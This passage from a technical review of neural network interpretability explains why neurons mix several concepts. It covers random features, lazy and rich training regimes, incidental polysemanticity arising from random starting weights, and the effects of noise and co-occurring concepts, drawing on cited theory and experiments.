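Combining the three readouts gives a weight of $8.56/m$ to neurons whose two input weights have opposite signs and $-3.54/m$ to neurons whose input weights are both positive. Neurons whose input weights are both negative output zero when only A and B can occur. With 1,000 neurons, the XOR reading has a standard deviation of about 0.14 when one concept is present and 0.15 when both are.

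Each neuron in this layer is an arbitrary mixture of the kind the strict random features hypothesis describes. Any particular AND or XOR appears only in a weighted sum over many neurons, not in a single one.

### What extra active concepts cost

If ten concepts are active, including A and B, the average contribution per neuron drops from 0.234 to 0.083, while its spread rises from 0.97 to 2.2. With the scale factor raised to $12.0/m$, the noise in a layer of 1,000 neurons is about 0.85, which makes the reading useless. Bringing the noise back to 0.13 takes about 42,000 neurons. With this readout, the required width grows roughly as the square of the number of active concepts, $s^2$. Hänni and colleagues chose the sign rule for convenience, and a readout fitted to the actual weights could do better.

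A scale factor of $4.28/m$, chosen for inputs that contain only A and B, gives an average reading of 0.36 when eight others are also present. For this reason, the detailed proof assumes that all input vectors have about the same length. If they don't, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that even out the lengths first.

Their proof also works when the concepts' input directions overlap slightly, so the input can itself be in superposition. But it covers only yes-or-no concepts and shows how the required width grows, not how many neurons a particular network needs. Hänni and colleagues also leave open whether a significant share of the concepts in real networks are sparse.

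### Telling inputs apart and generalising

A random layer that makes inputs easy to tell apart can also make it harder to apply what was learned about one input to another. Take inputs that each contain one colour and one shape, and random neurons that are simply on or off. Train a readout on circles by adding the neurons that fire for a red circle and subtracting those that fire for a blue one. Then test it on squares. Let $q$ be the share of neurons that any input activates, and $p$ the share of the neurons active for one input that stay active when its shape changes. The gap between red and blue squares, as a fraction of the gap between red and blue circles, is

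$$\frac{p - q}{1 - p}.$$

Unmixed neurons preserve the whole gap. The table shows the results for a random layer, with thresholds in standard deviations of the weighted sum. The noisy copies have a correlation of 0.9 with the original input.

| Threshold | Neurons active ($q$) | Still active for a noisy copy | Still active for a new shape ($p$) | Colour gap carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
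| 2 | 2.3% | 59% | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 45% | 6% | 6% |

Raising the threshold makes a layer's activity for a red circle and a red square much less similar, which helps if the two call for different responses. But it also removes most of what a readout could have transferred from circles to squares, and it makes the activity for noisy copies of the same input less similar. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with a threshold of three, more than half of noisy copies activate none of the neurons that the original input does.

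Barak, Rigotti and Fusi showed in 2013 that the share of active neurons controls this trade-off. The review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* applies the idea to the fruit fly's Kenyon cells. If each smell activated just one of the roughly 2,000 cells, the fly could represent only about 2,000 smells, and would miss a smell whenever the cell for it failed to respond. If smells activate groups of cells that partly overlap, the fly can recognise a smell despite noise and treat similar mixtures alike.

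The best amount of overlap depends on the task. Classical theories of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, assume that it has to tell random patterns apart, which favours sparse activity. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that the best activity level is substantially denser when the output varies smoothly with the input, as in motor control.

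*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* associates random nonlinear mixing with high discriminability and low generalisability, and associates a structured code with less mixing with the reverse. Fusi and colleagues, however, cite theoretical work in which random projections raise the dimension without compromising generalisation. These positions are closer than they sound, because the loss of generalisation depends on the neurons' threshold and activation function. For example, random ReLU neurons with no threshold carry over about 74% of the colour gap, compared with 50% for on-off neurons.

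### Targets that random neurons approximate badly

Random features also have limits that a better choice of threshold doesn't remove. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with a target that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. Ordinary gradient-based training can learn this target with a single linear neuron. But if the input weights are random and fixed, $m$ linear neurons can produce only targets in the $m$-dimensional space that their input weights span. On average, this space captures a fraction $m/n$ of the target's variance. With 1,000 inputs, 500 random neurons miss about half of the variance, even with the best output weights.

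Their main result replaces the weighted sum with a single ReLU neuron and assumes Gaussian inputs. The random features can be ordinary random neurons or the outputs of a deep random network. Let the target neuron's weight vector have length $n^3$ and let $u_i$ be the readout's weights. For a suitable offset in the target, a mean squared error of at most $1/50$ then almost certainly requires

$$m \cdot \max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cn}}{200\,n^4},$$

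where $c$ is a positive constant. So either the number of random features or the size of the readout weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Standard gradient methods, by contrast, can learn a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs.

The proof uses a zigzag wave that rises and falls many times along one direction in the input space. Any function chosen without knowledge of that direction has almost no correlation with the wave, so random features with moderate readout weights can't approximate it. The wave is a weighted sum of about $6n^2$ ReLU neurons that share the direction and differ in their offsets. If random features with moderate readout weights could approximate each of these neurons, they could also approximate the wave. So there must be at least one neuron that they can't approximate.

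The theorem requires a very close fit. With 100 inputs, the target neuron's weighted sum typically varies by about a million, while the permitted error is about 0.14. A random layer might still give a rough approximation good enough for some purposes. But the theorem does show that the success of random features can't explain everything that gradient training learns. If a network of moderate size fits such a target closely, its input weights must have moved away from their random starting values, contrary to the strict random features hypothesis.

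The AND and XOR of two concepts are easy by comparison. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, AND is the product $ab$ and XOR is $a + b - 2ab$, both polynomials of degree two. Yehudai and Shamir prove that a wide network can learn polynomials of low degree while its input weights stay close to their starting values, but the network size their proof requires grows exponentially with the degree, which is ten for the AND of ten concepts. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* similarly concludes that neural codes produced by random networks need many more neurons than the minimum to represent combinations of nearly all the variables at once.

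### Combinations that the network may never use

The random layer above has a readout for the AND of every pair of concepts, even though nobody designed it to compute ANDs. A researcher could train a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads a concept from a layer's activations, to detect "dog and HTTP request" with high accuracy. The next layer could also use this combination, but it may not. If that layer has 1,000 neurons, it forms only 1,000 weighted sums. Even if each sum read out a different pair, they would cover only 0.2% of the 499,500 pairs.

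A network can use accurate readings in further computation. If two readings are each within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron that adds them and subtracts 1 gives their AND to within $2\varepsilon$. To find out whether a network does this, a researcher has to change the activations along the readout's direction and see whether the output changes as expected.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that unused combinations could explain why probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. They also caution that a sparse autoencoder latent can match a recognisable concept and account for much of the variation in a layer's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept.

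## Does training keep the random mixture or replace it?

The strict random features hypothesis holds only if training takes place in the lazy regime, where the input weights hardly change from their random initial values and most of the learning happens in the readout. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call "rich", the input weights change a great deal.

### The linearised network

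Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x),$$

where $u_j$ is the readout weight of neuron $j$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed output scale. If training changes the weights only slightly, by $\Delta u_j$ and $\Delta w_j$, the output changes by approximately

$$\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[ \Delta u_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x) \;+\; u_j\, \mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0]\; \Delta w_j \cdot x \Big].$$

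Here $u_j$ and $w_j$ keep their starting values, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Adding this change to the starting output gives the linearised network, which is linear in the weight changes but not in the input $x$. The first term contains the random features from the kernel literature. The second contains copies of the input, each set to zero wherever its neuron was off at the start. Training the linearised network means choosing coefficients for these fixed functions.

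Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the network stays close to its linearised version until training stops. Every network does so for the first few steps, but in lazy training the loss falls a long way before the linear approximation breaks down.

### What makes a network lazy

Increasing the output scale $\alpha$ is one way to make a network lazy. If $\alpha$ doubles, the weights need to change only about half as much to produce the same change in output. Larger starting weights have a similar effect, provided the starting output stays small.

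A network small enough to solve exactly shows why it matters which weights are large. Two linear neurons receive the input 1, and the network outputs $u_1 w_1 - u_2 w_2$. Both neurons start with the same weights, so the output starts at zero. Gradient descent in very small steps then trains the network to output 1. The table gives the weights of the first neuron.

| Starting input weight | Starting readout weight | Final input weight | Final readout weight |
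|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.27 | 3.01 |

When all weights start at 3, they change by less than 3%, whereas weights that start at 0.1 grow tenfold. In the last two rows, nearly all the change is in the small weight, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. The strict hypothesis therefore requires large input weights in particular, because large readout weights make small input weights change more.

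Ostojic and Fusi attribute the lazy regime to large output weights, which is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the training of two-layer linear networks exactly and finds the same pattern as the table, with layers that start with large weights staying task-agnostic and layers that start with small ones becoming task-specific. A linear network can have small but well-organised input weights while its linearisation hardly changes, so "lazy" doesn't always mean that the input weights stay random. In nonlinear networks, Dominé and colleagues expect a large readout to cause rapid feature learning instead.

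Width matters too, but its effect depends on the output scale. Chizat and colleagues show that a network becomes lazy as it widens if $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, but not necessarily if it shrinks as $1/m$. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) adds that the total change in a wide network's weights isn't small even when its linearisation barely changes. If a million weights each change by 0.001, the weight vector moves a distance of 1. For the strict hypothesis, the individual changes matter rather than the total, because a neuron's mixture depends only on its own input weights.

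### Do good networks train lazily?

Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and raised the output scale in steps from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell and then levelled off. In a second experiment with wider networks, a standard VGG-11 classified 89.7% of test images correctly, compared with 61.7% for its lazy version. For a ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Every neuron they checked in the lazy networks was active for the same inputs before and after training.

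Part of that gap comes from a failure to fit the data, since the lazy VGG-11 reached only 61.0% on its own training images. Chizat and colleagues cite two other methods with fixed features that did much better, one using random features that reached 84.2% and a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. So networks can classify photographs fairly well without changing their input weights, but the standard networks that did best were far from lazy.

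### Single neurons in the two regimes

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) examined what each regime does to individual neurons. They trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on images of a blurred blob. The network had to report the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other, and two extra inputs indicated the context. The regimes differed only in the scale of the starting weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 3.0.

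At a scale of 3.0, the input weights stayed near their starting values and the neurons had heterogeneous selectivity, as the strict hypothesis predicts. These networks learned up to ten times faster but performed worse on noisy inputs. At a scale of 0.01, up to about 60% of the neurons learned to respond in only one context, and their weights aligned with the position relevant to that context. A neuroscientist would still call such a neuron mixed because it depends on both context and position, but it has largely stopped mixing the two positions.

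The context inputs produce this separation. If a neuron's weights from the two context inputs have opposite signs, one context can push its sum below zero, and the ReLU then silences it. Training can then connect the neuron to the position that matters in the other context without causing interference. When Flesch and colleagues removed the context-specific neurons, accuracy dropped to about 70%, while removing the neurons that ignored context did not lower it. In the lazy networks, the choice of which group to remove made little difference.

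Chance still affected the networks that learned features. The neurons that ended up ignoring context were those that started with strong positive weights from both context inputs. The random initial weights seem to have determined each neuron's role, even though training then changed those weights a great deal.

The starting scale alone doesn't determine the regime, either. Flesch and colleagues got the same structured result from large starting weights by adding a penalty on weight size, which shrinks the weights during training. Many practical networks use such a penalty.

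They also looked for the two patterns in brains. They scanned 32 people who were judging pictures of trees by leaf density in one context and branch density in the other. Activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex matched the feature-learning network better than the lazy one. Brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, so this result is only weak evidence about single cells. Two monkeys did a similar task with colour and motion while their neurons were recorded. In one monkey, about 65% of responsive neurons were selective for a stimulus property in the context where it mattered. The other monkey's neurons mostly followed one property throughout.

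A network can have learned structure even when its neurons' selectivity looks random. Ostojic and Fusi point out that, in the lazy version of such a task, the structure lies in the relation between a neuron's input and readout weights. Among neurons active only in the first context, those with a larger weight for the first stimulus property get a larger readout weight. Recording only the neurons' responses would not reveal this relation.

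### Feature learning can also produce mixed neurons

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) found a task where mixed neurons are not a reliable sign of lazy training, nor purer ones of feature learning, despite what the blob experiment suggests. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, each as a single active input, and has to output the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context. The rest are divided into three blocks, each required in only one context. The training does not penalise neurons that specialise in a single context, and the network has enough neurons to allow this.

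To work out what the network learns, Jarvis and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU is a linear neuron with a switch:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = g\,z, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If we know which switches are on for each input, the rest of the network is linear. We can then replace it with a gated linear network, which consists of several linear pathways, each on for a fixed set of inputs. Giving every neuron its own pathway would always work but explain nothing, so the researchers looked for the smallest set of pathways that reproduces the ReLU network's behaviour throughout training. The mathematics of linear networks then gives each pathway's learning speed, which depends on how strongly its inputs and target outputs are correlated over the examples for which it is on.

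Four pathways were enough. One is on for every input and learns what the contexts have in common. Each of the other three is on in two of the three contexts. No neuron in the ReLU network is specific to one context. A pathway that is on in two contexts also produces some wrong outputs, and the other pathways learn to cancel them.

The network settles on this arrangement because it lowers the loss fastest. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing input or output properties from a pathway can never speed up its learning, which favors pathways that use all of them. They also show that a one-layer ReLU network can switch pathways only by context or by single examples, which leaves few alternatives. They used simulation for the last comparison, between pathways on in one context and pathways on in two. The two-context version learned faster and, unlike the one-context version, matched the ReLU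 network's loss curve.

With three, four and five contexts, they found that each context-dependent pathway was on in all contexts but one. When they added a second hidden layer, a similar set of pathways appeared in that layer, while every neuron in the first layer was active for every input.

Applied to two contexts, the same rule would give pathways that are each on in one context, plus one that is always on. Flesch and colleagues saw roughly this, so the two results may well be compatible, although the tasks differ. Feature learning could then make a neuron look purer or more mixed, depending on how many contexts the network has to handle.

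These networks are small and the tasks have a regular structure. The method is informative only when a few pathways are enough, and the theory assumes that the weights line up with the main patterns in the data. The neurons also combine contexts of one task, which are more closely related than Korean text and HTTP requests. Jarvis and colleagues mention polysemantic neurons as a direction for future work. Still, their result shows that a neuron can be mixed without its weights having stayed random.

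### Between lazy and rich

More recent work treats the two regimes as ends of a range, and some of it finds differences that the range doesn't capture. Dominé and colleagues describe linear networks that start out lazy and learn features only once they can't reduce the loss further with the directions available at the start. Someone who measured such a network too early would misclassify it. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) finds that up to four kinds of behaviour can coexist across the directions of one network's activity. The lazy regime is the limit in which all directions show the same kind of behaviour.

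Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that the size of the weight change can't show how useful a network's features are. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, from different random starts. Some starts led to much larger weight changes than others, but the final networks separated the task's categories equally well. The networks that changed less had started with more useful activity patterns. A small weight change can therefore mean that the random start was already good enough, which fits the strict hypothesis.

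They also found that too much feature learning can hurt performance on new classes. They took networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, added only a new linear readout, and tested them on the 100 classes of a related dataset. Accuracy on the new classes rose with stronger feature learning, then dropped sharply at the extreme, although accuracy on the original ten classes held up.

### How far do the weights of practical networks move?

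A common measure is the relative distance from the start,

$$D = \frac{\lVert W - W_0 \rVert}{\lVert W_0 \rVert},$$

where $W_0$ holds the starting weights and $W$ the trained ones. Two independent random draws of the same size are about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured this distance between versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that started from different random seeds.

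The Gaussian layer from earlier shows roughly how much movement is compatible with the strict hypothesis. Suppose training pushes the weights in a random direction without changing their overall size, and neurons have a threshold of three. A neuron still responds to about 82% of its original concepts at $D = 0.14$, and to about 45% at $D = 0.45$. Distance can also be misleading. Halving every weight gives $D = 0.5$ but doesn't change the proportions of the mixture. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it compares only the directions of the two sets of weights.

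In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 124 million parameters using six optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. They used cosine similarity to compare the models' weights and activations with those at the start of training. After 5,000 steps, both had changed substantially, and they concluded that lazy training can't account for the behaviour they were studying. Their figures pool all the weights in a model, though, so a subset of neurons could have changed much less.

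Training changes some parts of a network more than others. In small transformers (the architecture behind most language models), *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found that the blocks containing the ReLU-like neurons accounted for most of the change in weight size, while the attention layers accounted for less. It also found that networks trained only on labelled examples stayed much closer to their random start than networks that first learned to predict parts of their own input.

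Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for traces of randomness without needing the starting weights. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along different directions, and for a large random matrix they follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. In the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama, many weight matrices had singular values outside the range this law allows, including the up-projection, whose rows are the neurons' input weights. In one BERT layer, the directions outside the random range also matched the main directions of the incoming activity much more closely than those inside it did. In Pythia, a layer near the input had fewer and smaller departures from the law than one near the output, so early layers may keep more of their random start.

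However, a matrix can fit the random curve without being close to its own starting values, since any new random draw would fit equally well. For example, the attention-output matrix in Pythia was aligned with the incoming activity after the first 1,000 updates, but it later lost that alignment and ended training with a random-looking spectrum.

A trained matrix can also be part random and part learned. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones in the attention layers of image models and found that the difference was concentrated in a few directions, even with ordinary starting weights. If the same were true of neurons' input weights, training would change a neuron's response to concepts along those directions and leave the rest of its random mixture in place.

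Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower task, moves the weights far less. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports relative changes of roughly 0.2% to 1.1%. It measures these changes from the pretrained weights, so they don't show how far the weights have moved from their original random values. Fine-tuning on this scale would probably preserve most of a neuron's mixture whether chance or earlier training had produced it.

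## Can random starting weights cause mixing when there are enough neurons for every concept?

Chance can determine which concepts end up on the same neuron even if training erases almost all of a layer's random starting weights. This is the idea behind incidental polysemanticity. Large weight changes during training are therefore evidence against the strict random features hypothesis, but not against incidental polysemanticity.

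### The model

*Incidental polysemanticity* works the idea out in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. There are $n$ inputs, one per concept, and $m$ hidden neurons. The output is

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W W^\top x).$$

The network uses the same weights into and out of the hidden layer. Row $i$ of $W$ is the direction of concept $i$, written $d_i$ as before. When only concept $i$ is present, the hidden activations are $d_i$, and the output for concept $k$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_k \cdot d_i)$. Every training input contains exactly one concept, and $m \ge n$, so each concept could have its own neuron. The weights start as independent Gaussian draws of typical size $1/\sqrt m$, so each direction starts with a length of about one and is spread over the whole layer.

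The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations' absolute values:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot d_k)^2 + \lambda \lVert d_i \rVert_1 \Big].$$

The hidden layer has no activation function, so without the penalty it would have no privileged basis. The penalty on a direction of length one is $\lambda\sqrt m$ if the direction is spread evenly over all the neurons, but only $\lambda$ if it lies on a single neuron.

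The squared error is zero when every direction has length one and no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Giving each concept its own neuron achieves this. So does putting two concepts on one neuron with weights of $+1$ and $-1$, because the output ReLU turns their dot product of $-1$ into zero. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, so both have the same loss.

### How one neuron wins

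Gradient descent changes each direction at the rate

$$\dot d_i = \underbrace{(1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)\, d_i}_{\text{benefit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k \ne i} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot d_k)\, d_k}_{\text{interference}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\, \mathrm{sign}(d_i)}_{\text{regularisation}},$$

leaving out a constant factor. The benefit term stretches all of a concept's weights in proportion to their size until the direction has length one. Interference pushes $d_i$ away from any direction less than 90 degrees from it. Regularisation pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, however large the weight is.

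Interference is weak at first if there are at least as many neurons as concepts. Without it, a weight of absolute size $a$ changes at the rate

$$(1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)\,a - \lambda = (1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)(a - \theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2}.$$

Weights above the threshold $\theta$ grow and weights below it shrink. The penalty has to start weak, with $\lambda$ well below $1/\sqrt m$, or every weight would immediately fall to zero.

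The threshold rises during training. The direction's length soon settles just below one, where benefit and regularisation balance. $\theta$ is then about $\lVert d_i \rVert^2 / \lVert d_i \rVert_1$, an average of the surviving weights that counts larger ones more heavily. Suppose a concept has four weights of 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. The threshold is 0.51, so the first two grow and the others shrink. By the time the smallest reaches zero, the other three are about 0.78, 0.56 and 0.22, and the threshold has risen to 0.62. The second weight, which grew at first, now shrinks too, and eventually only the largest is left.

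After training for a time $t$, a concept has roughly $1/(\lambda t)^2$ weights still above zero. With 100,000 neurons and $\lambda = 0.00001$, about 10,000 weights remain at time 1,000, 100 at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000. Only one neuron is therefore left for the concept after a time of order $1/\lambda$. The weights never change order, so without interference this is always the neuron with the largest starting weight.

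### Counting collisions

Two concepts collide when the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both. The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights.

If the signs match, the presence of one concept produces a false reading of the other, and this interference pushes both weights toward zero. The push is larger on the smaller weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the pushes are $0.7 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.18$ and $0.5 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.25$. One or both weights soon reach zero, and a concept whose weight does so ends up represented elsewhere. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a malign collision. If the signs differ, the output ReLU removes the false reading, so there is no interference. In this benign collision, the neuron continues to represent both concepts.

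The second concept's largest weight is equally likely to fall on any neuron, so two given concepts collide with probability $1/m$. The signs differ half the time. Over all pairs, the expected number of shared neurons is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 concepts, this gives:

| Neurons $m$ | Mixed neurons | Share of the layer | Concepts that share a neuron |
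|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 512 | 32 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |

The formula from counting pairs still works even in the narrowest layer, where three or more concepts often start on the same neuron, if concepts that lose a malign collision end up in random vacant places. Each neuron has one place for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so $n$ concepts fill $n$ of the $2m$ places. Both places on a given neuron are then full with probability of about $(n/2m)^2$, and multiplying by $m$ gives the expected number of neurons with two concepts, which is again $n^2/4m$. With 256 neurons for 256 concepts, about 64 neurons carry two concepts and about 64 carry none.

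Lecomte and colleagues trained the network on 256 concepts with between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, and the constant of one quarter was fairly accurate. The experiment is important because the theory is incomplete. Lecomte and colleagues have strong guarantees for how the weights become sparse without interference, but only an informal argument for all three forces together. In particular, they can't yet predict how often the largest starting weight stays the largest.

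A shortage of neurons can't explain this mixing, and adding a few more neurons doesn't remove it. The expected number of mixed neurons falls to one only at $n^2/4 = 16{,}384$ neurons, or 64 per concept. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) arrives at a similar width in a proof about sparse autoencoders. With at least $n^2$ neurons, each concept almost certainly starts with its own strongly aligned neuron, and the proof relies on this initial alignment.

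However, a neuron in Lecomte's model can represent at most two concepts. The model therefore doesn't directly explain the language-model neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Noise instead of a penalty

*Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that few practical networks have an L1 penalty on their activations. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second way to get the same result, through noise in the neurons.

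In a linear hidden layer, whether noise can favour single neurons depends on its distribution. Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron can't, because it is the same in all directions. Noise that adds either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each neuron can. If a concept lies on one neuron, the noise in its reading is always exactly $\pm\sigma$. If it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, the noise has the same typical size but exceeds $1.5\sigma$ about 7% of the time. When another concept shifts the reading to $-1.5\sigma$, the output ReLU therefore removes all the noise for the concept on one neuron, but lets some through for the concept spread over 100.

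This kind of noise can even make it better for concepts to share a neuron. If "dog" puts a shared neuron at $+1$ and "airplane" has a weight of $-1$, noise smaller than 1 can't produce a false reading of "airplane" when a dog is present. If "airplane" had its own neuron, the network would output a small false "airplane" signal half the time.

### What would a ReLU on the hidden layer change?

When two concepts share a neuron in a linear hidden layer, one raises its value and the other lowers it. Most documented polysemantic neurons, such as the cat-and-car neuron, instead come after an activation function and fire for all their concepts.

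Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer would prevent the benign collisions described above. A concept with a weight of $-1$ would leave the neuron at zero whether or not the concept was present, so the output couldn't recover it. Two concepts with positive weights would produce the same activation, so the network would output both whenever either was present.

An offset could let one neuron represent both signs. If the neuron rests at 1, one concept can raise it to 2 and another can lower it to 0. But the resting activity then adds $\lambda$ to the loss on nearly every input, while two separate neurons would add nothing when both concepts are absent. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that, even without negative activations, two concepts can share a neuron if they never occur in the same context and the rest of the network can distinguish the contexts. This seems closer to the text neuron, since a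 network can usually distinguish Korean prose from an HTTP request without that neuron.

Networks with hidden ReLUs can mix concepts even when they have spare neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover 512 concepts, with about eight active at once. All the networks reached the same loss, but their neurons ranged from mostly mixed to mostly monosemantic depending on the learning rate. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 concepts had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. When the neurons started with an offset of about $-1$, networks at every learning rate had many monosemantic neurons and few mixed ones.

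So the path of training can affect how much a ReLU layer mixes concepts, even when it has more than enough neurons for every concept and several concepts are present at once. But these mixed neurons probably didn't come from collisions between pairs of concepts, because most of them fired for a large share of the 512 concepts. A random projection into 64 dimensions had also made the concepts overlap before they reached the ReLU layer.

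Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 mixed neurons. The number rose with the size of the input, from 33 at 32 dimensions to 130 at 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mainly compute a linear correction to the output, so their mixing is useful rather than accidental. The equal losses depend on the task, since networks with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss when they had to compute the absolute difference between two sets of concepts.

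Jermyn and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the activations and found that too weak a penalty left more neurons mixed. This is compatible with Lecomte's model, even though the penalty is part of the cause of mixing there. Without the penalty, every neuron in that model would have a nonzero weight for every concept. The penalty reduces this to at most two concepts, and chance determines which neurons are left with two.

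### What if concepts occur together?

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on showing the network one concept at a time. If "dog" has a weight of $+1$ on a neuron and "airplane" has $-1$, an input with both leaves the neuron at zero, and the network outputs neither. The commenter predicted that mixing would fall sharply if concepts appeared independently of one another, and would probably vanish if they appeared often enough and training lasted long enough.

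Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters. They replied that most unrelated concepts very rarely occur together, so they expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time, but they had not tested this.

A rough calculation suggests that sharing a neuron adds little to the loss when two concepts rarely occur together. If each concept appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear on one input in 10,000. The squared error on such an input is 2, so sharing a neuron adds 0.0002 to the average loss. Failing to represent one of the concepts at all would add 0.01, or 50 times as much.

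The L1 penalty also makes sharing hard to undo once the other weights have reached zero. Suppose the direction for "dog" turns slightly and gains a weight of $\varepsilon$ on a spare neuron. If each concept appears with probability $p$, this lowers the average squared error by about $2p^2\varepsilon^2$ but raises the penalty by about $\lambda p\,\varepsilon$. The change reduces the loss only if

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\lambda}{2p}.$$

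For $p = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the new weight would have to exceed 0.05, and gradient descent would push any weight below half that size back to zero. If the penalty were much weaker, noise in the training steps might push the weight past this threshold. Otherwise, co-occurrence would have to separate the concepts early in training, before their other weights disappear. The commenter's prediction may therefore fail for rare concepts even after long training, though it is still plausible for common ones.

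*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes more exactly which combinations matter. It covers networks with more neurons than variables, in which activations can't be negative and the loss penalizes both activity and large weights. For linear autoencoders of this kind, it derives the condition under which each neuron represents at most one variable in the best solution.

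Two uncorrelated variables that each range from $-1$ to 1 illustrate the main idea. A neuron that encodes one of them needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero, so the offsets of two such neurons add $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the squared activity. If both variables sometimes equal $-1$ together, a neuron that encodes their sum needs an offset of 2, which adds 4, so separate neurons use less squared activity. But if the sum never falls below $-1.2$, an offset of 1.2 is enough. This adds only 1.44, so mixing uses less.

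Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks, including ones with a ReLU. Removing extreme combinations from the training data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left every combination possible. So even with spare neurons, the best solution can mix variables, but here the data determine what gets mixed, not the starting weights. The exact theory assumes perfect reconstruction, so a single rare combination can be enough to keep the variables separate. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best solution ignored very rare combinations, which supports the reply by Lecomte and colleagues.

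Some evidence from language models also suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the mixing. *Signal in the Noise* found that Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small share some patterns of interference between unrelated concepts, which we wouldn't expect if the interference came only from collisions in two independent random starts. Shi and colleagues regard the collision mechanism as established in simplified settings.

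### Two roles for chance

When random weights are frozen, chance determines a neuron's whole mixture of concepts. In Lecomte's model, chance determines only each concept's preferred neuron and sign, and training removes nearly all the other weights. A network with 256 concepts and 4,096 neurons starts with about a million weights, and only 256 remain after training.

If each concept ends up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest, the cosine similarity between a concept's starting and final weights in that network is only about 0.06. By the measures of weight movement in the previous section, this is strong feature learning, but different random starting weights would have put different pairs of concepts on the same neuron.

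The two kinds of chance also differ in how width affects them. Widening Lecomte's network from 256 to 4,096 neurons cuts the expected share of mixed neurons from 25% to 0.1%, but widening a frozen random layer with a fixed threshold leaves the share unchanged.

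## How does learned superposition explain mixed neurons?

If a layer has more concepts to represent than neurons, it must either drop some of them or let them overlap. According to the learned superposition explanation, training leads to whichever option gives the lower loss, which is often overlap when concepts are rare.

### Two concepts in one dimension

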